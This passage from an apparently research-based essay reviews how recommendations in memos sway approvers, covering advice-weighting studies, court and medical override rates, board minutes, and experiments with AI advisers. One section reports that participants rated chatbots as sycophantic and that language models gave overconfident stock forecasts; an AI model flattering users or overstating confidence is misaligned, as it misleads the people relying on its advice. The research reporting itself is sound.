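Committee members may remember last year's figures too, so the first test would work best with people new to the company or with a business it has just bought. Telling some committees that an outgoing manager set last year's figures arbitrarily would also help show whether people follow the figures as advice or merely because they have seen them.

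Company records could provide another test when an accident distorts one year's spending. Suppose a unit that normally needs €20 million receives €30 million because of a flood. If it still receives €30 million the next year, when it has nothing left to repair, neither adjustment costs nor long projects can easily explain the extra money. Bargaining still could, because a unit head who has had €30 million may fight to keep it, so researchers would also need cases in which the unit had a new head before the committee set the next budget.

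## How much weight people give to a recommendation

Unlike the Friday clause, the label "Plan A (recommended)" has an effect only if someone takes the drafter's advice. Psychologists have studied advice for decades, though mostly advice about numbers.

In the usual experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate and then gives a final answer. Weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

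weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a finance director expects a plant closure to cost €40 million, the drafter estimates €60 million, and the director settles on €46 million. She moved €6 million of the €20 million between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the drafter's figure, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

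This measure does not fit approval memos well. It requires a first estimate, but an approver often reads the recommendation before forming any view. A committee that must choose between Plan A and Plan B also cannot move 30% of the way from one to the other. If the memo recommends Plan A and the committee approves it, the committee may have done so because of the recommendation or because it already preferred Plan A.

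Random assignment avoids both difficulties. Suppose half of a company's budget committees read a memo that recommends spending €40 million, and the other half read the same memo but with a recommendation of €60 million. If they approve €47 million and €53 million on average, the €20 million difference in recommendations changed the average approval by €6 million, which is again a share of 0.3. Nobody had to write down a first estimate. For a choice between plans, researchers can recommend Plan A to some people and Plan B to others, then compare how many choose each.

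### Too little weight on other people's estimates

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their judgements 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when the adviser sounded expert or otherwise reliable. The adviser's apparent quality was the only characteristic that independently predicted how much weight people gave the advice overall. Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference.

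In 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger called the preference for one's own estimate egocentric discounting. A common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger also argued that people give more weight to the risk of bad advice than to the benefit of good advice, so they treat an average adviser much like a bad one. The pooled figures fit that argument fairly well, since neutral advisers were only five points above poor ones but 11 points below good ones.

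Approvers may discount advice less than these participants did, because a memo sets out the drafter's reasons at length and an approver with only an hour to review it has few reasons of her own. Bailey and colleagues cite studies in which people took more advice when they knew little about the subject or found the decision hard. In their own analysis, people also gave neutral advisers more weight on subjective or uncertain questions, such as a sales forecast, than on questions with a definite answer. Most proposals that reach a board depend on uncertain forecasts.

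Few of the participants resembled executives. One of the pooled studies, De Wit et al. (2017), asked 199 professionals in Chile and the Netherlands to estimate the cost of holidays and furniture. Their weight of advice was 0.40, close to the overall average.

Discounting advice usually makes estimates worse. The table shows how far off the finance director would be, in millions of euros, if she kept her own estimate of 40, adopted the drafter's 60 or used their average of 50.

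| True cost | Own estimate | Drafter's estimate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 too low | 10 too high | No error |
| 55 | 15 too low | 5 too high | 5 too low |
| 70 | 30 too low | 10 too low | 20 too low |

When the true cost lies between the two estimates, their errors partly cancel, and averaging them does better than picking one at random. When both estimates are too low, as in the last row, averaging gives the same error as the expected error of a random pick. Choosing one estimate is therefore better only if the director can tell reliably enough which is more accurate. Bednarik and Schultze report in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* that averaging beat choosing in most of the situations earlier research compared.

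Equal weights are not always best, however. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the ideal weight on the advice is

(director's typical error)² / [(director's typical error)² + (drafter's typical error)²].

If the director is typically wrong by €20 million and the drafter by €10 million, the ideal weight on the drafter's estimate is 400 / 500, or 0.8. The 48% weight that people gave to seemingly good advisers would be right only if those advisers were about as accurate as the people they advised. A drafter who has spent weeks on the file may well deserve more than 48%, if the drafter is honest.

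### Choosing instead of averaging

An average weight of 0.3 can arise when ten directors each move 30% of the way towards the drafter's figure, or when seven ignore it and three adopt it outright. In 2009, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found that people often choose one of two opinions outright, as in the second case, when averaging the two would serve them better.

*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a conference paper by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. It distinguishes between declining advice, adopting it completely and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall, and complete adoption was fairly rare. But the studies varied a good deal, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

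When a memo offers two fixed plans, the committee can only adopt the recommendation or decline it. Someone who would have moved 30% of the way toward a recommended number might keep her original choice, or might switch because she had only a slight preference. Weights from estimation experiments therefore cannot predict how many approvers will switch to a plan because it is labelled "recommended". They would apply more directly to a memo that asks for a sum of money, since a committee can approve €46 million instead of €60 million.

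### Confident advisers and interested ones

Readers seldom know how accurate a drafter has been, so they look for other signs, such as confidence. In an experiment that Paul Price and Eric Stone published in 2004, people tended to prefer a financial analyst who gave extreme probabilities to one whose moderate probabilities were better justified, apparently because they took confidence as a sign of knowledge.

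Telling readers about a conflict of interest does not reliably protect them. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and rewarded some advisers for high estimates instead of accurate ones. When the estimators knew about this incentive, the advisers exaggerated more. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the exaggeration. A memo disclosing that the drafter's division would gain from the project could have the same result.

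Exaggeration also makes sense with any reader who habitually discounts advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who wants a particular final decision and knows how much weight the reader will give to the advice. If the finance director starts from €40 million and gives advice a weight of 0.3, a drafter who wants her to settle on €46 million should recommend 40 + 6 / 0.3 = €60 million. A recommendation of €60 million could therefore be the drafter's honest estimate or the figure needed to get €46 million.

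The model assumes the reader takes the recommendation at face value. A director who suspected the tactic would discount recommendations further, and would then give too little weight to those from an honest drafter.

The model also covers a reader who may ask a personal AI assistant for a second opinion. If the adviser knows that the reader always asks and can predict the assistant's answer, the adviser can offset it by exaggerating in the opposite direction. If the reader asks only sometimes, no single recommendation works both when she asks and when she doesn't. By this reasoning, a director is harder to steer when the drafter cannot tell whether she will consult anyone else.

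### Recommendations placed at random

The experiments closest to labelling an option as recommended vary which option gets the label. *Beyond social influence* (Arroyos-Calvera, Lohse and McDonald, 2024) reports two online experiments with 1,280 people in the United Kingdom. Participants chose between two options that affected their own payment, someone else's or both. For example, a participant could take 100 and leave another person 40, or take 80 and leave the other person 55. Some participants saw no recommendation, and others saw one for an option that had been popular with earlier participants. A further group saw a recommendation that a computer had picked at random, and was told that the computer was equally likely to recommend either option.

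Even the random recommendations had an effect. In the problems about dividing money, recommendations of both kinds generally shifted choices by about 5 to 10 percentage points. In the problems about risk, participants chose between lotteries such as an even chance of 10 or 70 and an even chance of 50 or 60. Without a recommendation, 91% chose the safer lottery, which also paid more on average. Recommending the riskier one lowered that share by 6 to 11 points. Recommending the safer one raised it by only 1 to 4 points, though it had little room to rise.

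In almost every comparison, the effects of random recommendations were statistically indistinguishable from the effects of those that reflected popularity. Learning from advice is a poor explanation for this, because a coin toss carries no information about which option is better. A follow-up with 481 participants found partial support for three other explanations. People may use the recommendation as an anchor or tie-breaker, feel that they ought to follow it, or use it to shift responsibility for a selfish choice. All three could apply to a committee, even if the drafter doesn't know which option is better.

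The timing of the recommendation made no detectable difference. In one experiment, participants made a choice, saw the recommendation and then chose again. In the other, they saw the recommendation while making their only choice, as memo readers usually do. The label may therefore have about as much effect on an approver who has already formed a view as on one who has not, at least when the choice is simple and the stakes are small.

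Who makes a recommendation can affect what customers buy. Bookwala, Gallemore and Gómez-Miñambres (2021), in *The Influence of Food Recommendations*, ran a field experiment at two food festivals, where visitors chose between a bakery's best-selling cupcake and the one its baker recommended. They varied whether the menu disclosed these facts. The "most popular" label raised demand significantly, but the baker's recommendation did not. A drafter's "recommended" label is more like the baker's recommendation, since it reports what one interested party prefers. However, customers may have had firm tastes in cupcakes, and a non-significant result does not rule out a smaller effect.

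If a label assigned at random can change 5 or 10 choices in a hundred, an approver should not assume that "(recommended)" is harmless when the case for the recommended option is weak. But choices about cupcakes and small payments cannot show how much the label would influence a board. Directors have more at stake than the participants in these studies, and better reason to think that the recommendation contains information.

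### From algorithm aversion to advice from language models

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite effect, algorithm appreciation, in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Dietvorst later found a pattern that helps reconcile the two results. People resist an algorithm less when they keep some control over the final decision, as an approver always does, at least formally.

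Unlike those algorithms, language models can argue for a recommendation as well as state it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of both the recommendation and the argument on 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 who invest their own workplace pensions. Participants divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system and could then revise their choice. Their bonus depended on the simulated performance of their final portfolio.

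The researchers gave the same product information to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and obtained a portfolio from each. One portfolio was aggressive, with 30% in a very high-risk product, and the other was conservative, with 5% in that product. Each participant saw one of the two at random and did not know which model had produced it. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%).

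In the same study, 81% of participants revised their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, typically by about half of the suggested adjustment. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve the return they could expect for that risk. Participants' own judgment was not a reliable check either, since 27% believed that their original portfolio offered a higher return at lower risk than the AI portfolio, but this was true of only 3%.

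Half the participants also read a short paragraph explaining the portfolio. The share that passed through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. By a rough calculation, the explanation's effect could be anything from a slight reduction to an increase of about 20 percentage points, so an explanation could still matter. Its quality may matter more than its presence. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when the justification was bad. The pension study compared a reasonable explanation with none and did not test a bad one.

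Choi and colleagues ran their experiment in spring 2024, on models that have since been superseded, and did not include a human adviser. Liu and Sinchaisri did include one, in an online game in which participants forecast figures for a city's services. When participants received advice from both a workplace AI system and a personal one, they gave roughly a third of the weight to their own first forecast and two-thirds to the two AI systems together. The experiment had only 69 participants, too few to establish whether people give AI advice more weight than human advice.

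People can also rate an AI adviser highly without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a real donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person or without any advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

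The charity result may not contradict the pension result. The pension advice pointed everyone in a group towards the same portfolio, while a sycophantic chatbot might encourage a generous person to give and a reluctant one to hold back, which would leave the average unchanged. People may also have firmer views about giving to charity than about 11 investment products. An approver who has never seen the figures before is probably more like the pension saver.

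*Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes* (Keding and Meissner, 2021) presented 150 senior executives with a hypothetical investment in research and development. The executives trusted advice from an AI system more than advice from a human, and it influenced their choices more. They also thought the resulting decision was better, partly because the process seemed more structured. Their greater trust in the AI was overreliance, as the title has it, only if the AI's advice was no better than a human's. The experiment also predates the chatbots that executives now use, so participants read about an AI adviser but could not question it.

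### Executives forecast Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, showed managers and executives a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the chipmaker, and asked them to privately forecast the price one month ahead. Some participants then discussed the question in small groups, while others consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast. The article's abstract gives the number of participants as nearly 300, while Çelebi's (2025) press account, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, gives it as more than 300. Çelebi also reports that the researchers randomly assigned participants to either discussion or ChatGPT, and that the first forecasts were similar across the two conditions.

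| | After consulting ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
| Forecasts with decimals, a sign of overconfidence | More common | Less common |
| Accuracy compared with the first forecast | Worse | Better |

The change in optimism is the most solid of these results, because it rests on several hundred forecasts and random assignment. A later study, *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025), suggests a reason for it. The study found that language models' share forecasts were too optimistic and extended recent trends too far, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. Nvidia's price had been rising steeply, so a chatbot with this tendency would have pushed forecasts up. The models' confidence intervals were also too narrow.

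The result on accuracy is much weaker than you would expect from the number of participants. Everyone forecast Nvidia's share price over the same month, so a single closing price decided which group had done better. If Nvidia had risen well above all the forecasts, the ChatGPT group would have been more accurate, with the same advice and the same reactions to it. Testing whether ChatGPT makes executives worse forecasters would require forecasts of many companies' shares over many months.

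The experiment also cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of working alone, because it had no group that reconsidered the forecast without help. Discussion may improve forecasts whatever it is compared with. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that peers made one another more cautious and that the chatbot's detailed, confident answers gave it an air of authority. People may simply have copied the decimals from the chatbot's answers. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment also lacked live market data, which many current systems have.

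The difference in direction may matter most for approval memos. Executives who began with similar forecasts ended up about $7 apart, on average, depending on whom they had consulted. If committee members each ask a chatbot about a proposal before the meeting, they could start the discussion with a shared bias, whereas independent errors would partly cancel out.

### What executives say about trusting AI

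Surveys about AI have covered far more executives than experiments have. In August 2026, the research and media company Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work, at companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of the 503 executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of the 2,952 individual contributors (staff who manage nobody).

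The article's headline is easy to misread. Executives were twice as likely as individual contributors to say this, but two-thirds of them did not. Among the 1,547 managers below them, 34.8% said the same, which is within the executives' margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The difference is therefore between people who manage others and people who don't.

That line may reflect differences in people's work as much as in their characters. Brian Elliott, a co-author of the survey report, told Peck that AI is good at producing an executive summary but less good at solving the specific problems that individual contributors face. An executive thinking of summaries and an engineer thinking of a faulty component could both be judging AI accurately. The survey also left out people who do not use AI at work, who presumably trust it less. Its "executives" included vice-presidents,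 owners and founders, not only the most senior officers. Above all, it asked what people believe about their own trust, not what they do when an AI system disagrees with them on a decision that matters.

Surveys by software companies report higher figures and deserve more caution. In a survey by Confluent, which sells data-streaming software, 46% of British business leaders said they relied on AI more than on colleagues' advice, and 70% said they second-guessed themselves when AI disagreed with them. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports these results without a sample size. It also reports that 91% would feel more confident using AI with real-time data, which Confluent's products supply. Another software company, SAS, commissioned a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports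 that about three-quarters trusted generative AI, but only 66% trusted AI agents, which act with more autonomy.

Stated attitudes may still be related to how well people use advice. ITPro also describes research at Lancaster University in which participants tried to distinguish real faces from synthetic ones with guidance from either an AI system or a human. Those with more positive attitudes to AI did worse, but only when the guidance came from AI. Judging faces is very different from approving an investment, and because the researchers did not assign people their attitudes, the study cannot show that those attitudes caused the worse performance. If the same pattern held in a boardroom, the third of executives who trust AI over themselves would be the least likely to notice a bad recommendation from it.

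## How often professionals accept or override recommendations

The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that professionals follow, is the easiest figure to count. The override rate is the share they reject or change. Neither rate measures how much the recommendations change their decisions.

Suppose committees approve Plan A 92% of the time when it is marked "(recommended)", but would have chosen it 85% of the time if no option were marked. The label then explains at most 7 percentage points, and fewer if the drafter also argued harder for Plan A when marking it. A label's causal effect is the change in how often committees choose an option when the drafter moves the label to it, and this depends on where the label was before. If only 75% choose Plan A when Plan B has the label, moving the label from B to A raises support for A by 17 points.

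A high acceptance rate does not by itself show that a recommendation influenced the decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination. An AI system tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal", but only radiologists who opened the images in a particular viewer saw the tag. When at least one of the two used that viewer, 5.2% of the tagged examinations still went to a consensus conference, the next step if either reader suspects cancer. The radiologists thus accepted about 95% of the tags. When neither used the viewer, 5.1% of the tagged examinations went to a conference, so radiologists agreed with the tag about as often when they could not see it.

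The comparison is crude because the radiologists chose when to use the viewer, and often only one of the two used it. The tag may also have changed how closely they looked. Those using the viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 seconds on the others, though the tagged images may have been easier to read.

### A recommendation that judges often declined

In Kentucky's courts, by contrast, a recommendation had a low acceptance rate but a large effect. In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without requiring them to post money. Court officers already calculated these scores and could report them to judges by phone, so the law added a recommendation to an existing prediction. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the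 change.

Before a law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, judges released 31% of them on those terms. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Judges still declined the recommendation about half the time, but it seems to have changed roughly one decision in seven.

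The law also required judges to consider the scores, which could explain part of the increase. Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases, and concludes that the recommendation itself caused most of the change. Albright also looked at people who faced only minor charges and had none of the listed risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from a "low risk" score for these people, but releases without money bail still rose by about 15 points.

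The acceptance rate was low largely because the legislature set the score cutoff so high. The recommendation of leniency covered about 90% of defendants, whereas judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. Albright calculates that to match existing practice, the state would have had to recommend leniency for scores below 4 instead of below 14. Judges would then probably have accepted the recommendation far more often, but it would have changed far fewer decisions. An override rate therefore partly measures how far a recommendation departs from what people already do.

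Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. If a defendant commits a crime after being released, the judge can point out that the state recommended release. The judges already knew the risk level, so a recommendation that only conveyed it should have had no effect. The result suggests that something else influenced them, but not necessarily fear of blame. They may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or learned from the law that the state considered a moderate risk acceptable.

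Mistakes in recommendations can also serve as natural experiments. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were mistakenly high or low still affected the sentences judges imposed.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason and did so in 18% of cases.

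Most of the agreement in the remaining 82% of cases would arise even without deference. The algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants, and judges released 83%. A judge who released 83% of defendants at random would agree with the algorithm about 72% of the time.

Comparing defendants just either side of the threshold where the recommendation switches from release to detention gives a better measure of influence. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points there. However, the risk score that judges saw also rose from 5 to 6 at that threshold, so the drop combines the effects of the score and the recommendation. At the corresponding threshold in Kentucky, the gap in the rate of release without money bail was 12.7 percentage points after the law, but a gap of 6.5 points already existed before the state made any recommendations.

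Angelova and colleagues tested whether overrides helped by comparing the defendants each judge released with those the algorithm would have released at the same release rate. Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

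On average, the overrides increased the share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The 10% who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as the rest, so a judge's override rate did not indicate how good the overrides were.

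*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled jobs and let managers decide whom to hire. Managers who appeared to override the test's recommendations more often made worse hires on average. They may also have been poor recruiters for other reasons, so the comparison does not show that each override was a mistake. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it, according to *Testing vs. Discretion*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the study. This figure measures the effect of introducing the test, not of following its recommendation in every case.

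In 2020, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha reported a field experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could override an automated system that decided which products to stock. The overrides reduced profitability by almost 6% overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. Merchants' knowledge should be most useful for new products, because a system that learns from past sales has little data on them.

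The German screening programme had a second feature, which measures influence more directly than the "normal" tag. If a radiologist judged an examination to be normal but the system classified it as highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert. Accepting it meant changing a judgement the radiologist had already made. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%), and 204 of the women whose alerts were accepted turned out to have breast cancer.

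The second reader might have caught some of these cancers without the alert. To know whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts, researchers would have to follow those women for later cancers. Overall, after adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI viewer and 5.7 without it, with no increase in the share of women called back for further tests. However, the radiologists chose when to use the viewer, and some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the system.

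An earlier rollout, described in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023), produced a similar gain by using the AI system only after two radiologists had read the images as usual. The system then flagged further cases for human review, and the process found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women.

In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 patient visits in which some clinicians had a language-model assistant. The assistant commented on their decisions but left the final choice to them. Physicians who reviewed the records found about 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among these clinicians than among those without the assistant. The lower error rates suggest that the comments changed what clinicians did, which an acceptance rate alone could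 not show. OpenAI supplied the model, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Why override rates differ so widely

The highest override rates come from hospitals, where software warns physicians of possible problems with prescriptions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. The table compares this range with rates in the other settings.

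| Recommendation | How often it appears | What overriding takes | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" tag on a mammogram | 59% of examinations with the AI viewer | Declaring the images suspicious | 5% |
| Alert after a radiologist's "normal" reading | 0.9% of examinations with the AI viewer | Rejecting a prompt | 52% |
| Release before trial, mid-Atlantic city | 84% of cases | Deciding otherwise | 12% |
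| Detention before trial, mid-Atlantic city | 16% of cases | Deciding otherwise | 54% |
| Release without money bail, Kentucky | About 90% of cases | A few words to a court officer | About half |
| Prescribing alert | 10.5% of orders at one hospital | Usually a click or a short reason | 49% to 96% across studies |

People who keep seeing irrelevant warnings may well start dismissing them without reading them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders at the hospital in the last row. Reviewers examined 382 of these alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant, so a physician who dismissed all 382 would have been right about 93% of the time. The share of relevant alerts is probably higher overall, because the reviewers deliberately picked drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode.

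A high override rate can mean that users are careless or that the advice is poor. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) therefore reviews separately how often clinicians override alerts and how often they are right to do so.

How often professionals follow recommendations also depends on the consequences of a mistake, particularly for the person deciding. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra deference seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

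Fear of blame does not explain the whole pattern. A judge who releases a dangerous defendant attracts more criticism than one who detains a harmless one, so judges who fear blame should override recommendations to release more often than recommendations to detain. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release. The law there directs judges to release most defendants, and this may have outweighed their worry about criticism.

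The effort of overriding a recommendation explains less about override rates than one might expect. Kentucky's judges needed only to say something like "flight risk" to the officer on the phone, yet the recommendation had a large effect. Sending a mammogram tagged "normal" to a conference takes more work than rejecting a prompt, but radiologists sent these mammograms just as rarely when they had not seen the tag. So the tag's low override rate must have another cause, most likely that the images looked normal.

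Some professionals also know things that the system does not. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the judges who outperformed the algorithm attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm used. The less skilled judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. Private information gives people a reason to override a recommendation, but it doesn't ensure that they will do it well. An approver may override because they know that a rival is about to leave the market, or just because they remember a similar project that failed.

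Recording overrides affects both professionals' behaviour and the statistics. A judge who has to give a reason for disagreeing with a recommendation may decide it isn't worth it. Researchers can also count only the disagreements that are recorded. If a finance director persuades the drafter to halve a budget request the day before the meeting, and the committee approves the smaller request, the minutes show only an acceptance.

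These settings differ in too many ways for anyone to say how much each factor contributes. Finding out would take experiments within one organisation, such as showing some physicians only the most serious alerts.

### What boards approve

Boards usually keep their minutes private. For *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) obtained a year of minutes from each of 11 Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009, and recorded what each person said. The paper gives two figures for the number of decisions in the minutes, 1,037 and 1,422.

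Boards rejected or changed the chief executive's proposal at the vote in only 2.5% of cases, and rejected it outright in 0.9%. In 99% of cases, they saw a single option to accept or refuse. Directors split in about 3% of votes.

These figures are acceptance rates without a comparison group, so nobody knows what the boards would have decided if management had recommended something else or made no recommendation. The figures could mean that boards defer to management on everything, or that management has learned to recommend what boards will approve.

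Suppose management drafts 100 proposals in a year and sounds out the chair on each. Her reactions lead it to drop 10 and rewrite 20. The board then rejects 2 of the 90 proposals that reach a vote. Its minutes show an approval rate of almost 98%, although the chair or the board stopped or changed 32 of the 100 proposals. Management has good reason to consult the chair first, since losing a vote is embarrassing and a proposal that will fail is not worth presenting.

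The minutes cannot confirm this, because they leave out conversations outside the boardroom. They do show that directors often disagreed before the vote, and that those in the minority often ended up voting with the majority. Boards asked for more information, took their own initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal on about 19% of all issues, and did at least one of these in 63% of meetings. The rate of 2.5% therefore understates how actively the boards took part.

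Two of the boards thought the annual budget was far too high. One told its chief executive to prepare a new budget with large cuts. The other board's chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved it unchanged. The second case counts as agreement in the statistics, although the directors still thought the budget was too high and had been persuaded only that the chief executive would take a refusal personally.

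Approved proposals can also receive very different amounts of scrutiny. Two large firms asked their boards to approve costly early-retirement plans. At the first firm, the chief executive gave a total cost without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the board agreed almost at once. At the second, the board received a detailed breakdown, asked which employees would qualify and which professions the company would recruit from, and approved the plan only at its next meeting. Both plans passed, so the difference in scrutiny can't be seen from the voting record.

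Some important decisions never came to a vote. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new one and informed the board, which later approved only the legal documents. Boards refused or amended 1% of proposals on business matters, compared with 4.5% on personnel and benefits. Directors may have felt less able to challenge management on business matters, or management may have prepared more carefully when more was at stake.

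The directors also did not seem eager to choose for themselves. They expected management to make a recommendation and did not see it as an intrusion on their judgment. Some asked to see alternatives, but they usually wanted management to mark the one it preferred. One board had to pick between two sets of accounting assumptions on which the parties involved disagreed, but it refused for several months and told them to agree on a single set.

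Boards elsewhere may be more assertive. Government ministers appointed these directors, who earned between $185 and $350 per meeting. Their reappointment did not depend on how the company performed. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active, but note that interviews at large listed companies had also found directors reluctant to confront the chief executive.

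In 2005, the economist Ellen Meade compared the votes of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, with transcripts of its meetings from 1989 to 1997. In discussion, members disagreed with the chairman's proposed interest rate about 30% of the time, but the official rate of dissent was 7.5%. Most of those who disagreed still voted for the proposal, even though they were experienced people deciding in their own field.

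A company could learn more about its board by keeping the first draft of each proposal and comparing it with the version that went to a vote. If proposals change a lot after informal talks with directors, the board has influence that its minutes do not show. The final memo's wording would then matter less than that of whatever the chair read first.

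## Where information is placed in financial reports

A drafter also decides which facts go on the first page of a memo and which go in the appendix. Few researchers have studied how executives react to that choice, but accounting researchers have long studied how readers react to the placement of information in company accounts. Many of their participants are financial analysts, who read accounts for a living.

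### Why the position of a figure can matter

Suppose a division reports a profit of €10 million, and a note on page 30 explains that €2 million of it came from selling a warehouse. An approver forecasting next year's profit should start from €8 million, but may start from €10 million.

One possible cause is functional fixation, which means accepting a figure's label without adjusting for how the figure was calculated. A fixated approver may know about the warehouse sale and still treat the €10 million as ordinary profit. An approver with limited attention never reaches the note on page 30. A careful approver may read the note and infer from its position that the drafter considers the sale unimportant, perhaps because the division sells a building most years. This inference can be reasonable, and is an example of information leakage.

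Moving the note to the first page would help the inattentive approver, but the fixated approver may also need to see the recalculated figure of €8 million.

In *Why does fixation persist?*, Luft and Shields (2001) found signs of fixation in an experiment on spending on intangibles, such as research. A company can expense this spending, counting it all as a cost at once, or capitalise it, recording an asset and spreading the cost over several years. Participants predicted future profits from the spending less accurately and less consistently when the company had expensed it. The experiment's design ruled out several other explanations.

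### Profit from selling shares and buying them back

*Earnings* (Hirst and Hopkins, 2000) describes two linked experiments with buy-side analysts, who work for investment funds and other investors. The experiments used an American accounting rule of the time, under which a rise in the value of an industrial company's shareholdings usually counted towards net income only when the company sold them. A company could therefore raise its reported profit by selling shares that had risen in value and buying similar ones straight back.

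In the first experiment, 47 analysts and portfolio managers, with an average of 14 years' experience, valued a fictional maker of measuring instruments. Each saw one of three versions of its accounts. In the first, the company kept its shareholdings and its net income stayed flat, at $8.0 million in the latest year. In the second, it sold and rebought shares, and its net income grew by 11% a year to $10.0 million, although its total assets, debts and equity were the same. In the third, net income grew just as fast because the company sold more of its products.

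On average, the analysts valued the company's own shares at $11.25 when it had kept its holdings, $15.78 when it had sold and rebought them, and $16.31 when its product sales had grown. The $4.53 gap between the first two figures corresponds to a *d* of about 1.3.

The extra profit justifies only part of the gap. Earnings per share were $0.81 in the first version and $1.00 in the second, so the analysts valued the company at about 13.9 and 15.8 times its earnings. If they had used the lower multiple both times, the gap would have been about $2.60. The other $1.90 came from the higher multiple, probably because the analysts took the trading gains as a sign of growth. They also rated the company's prospects for earnings growth higher when it had sold and rebought shares.

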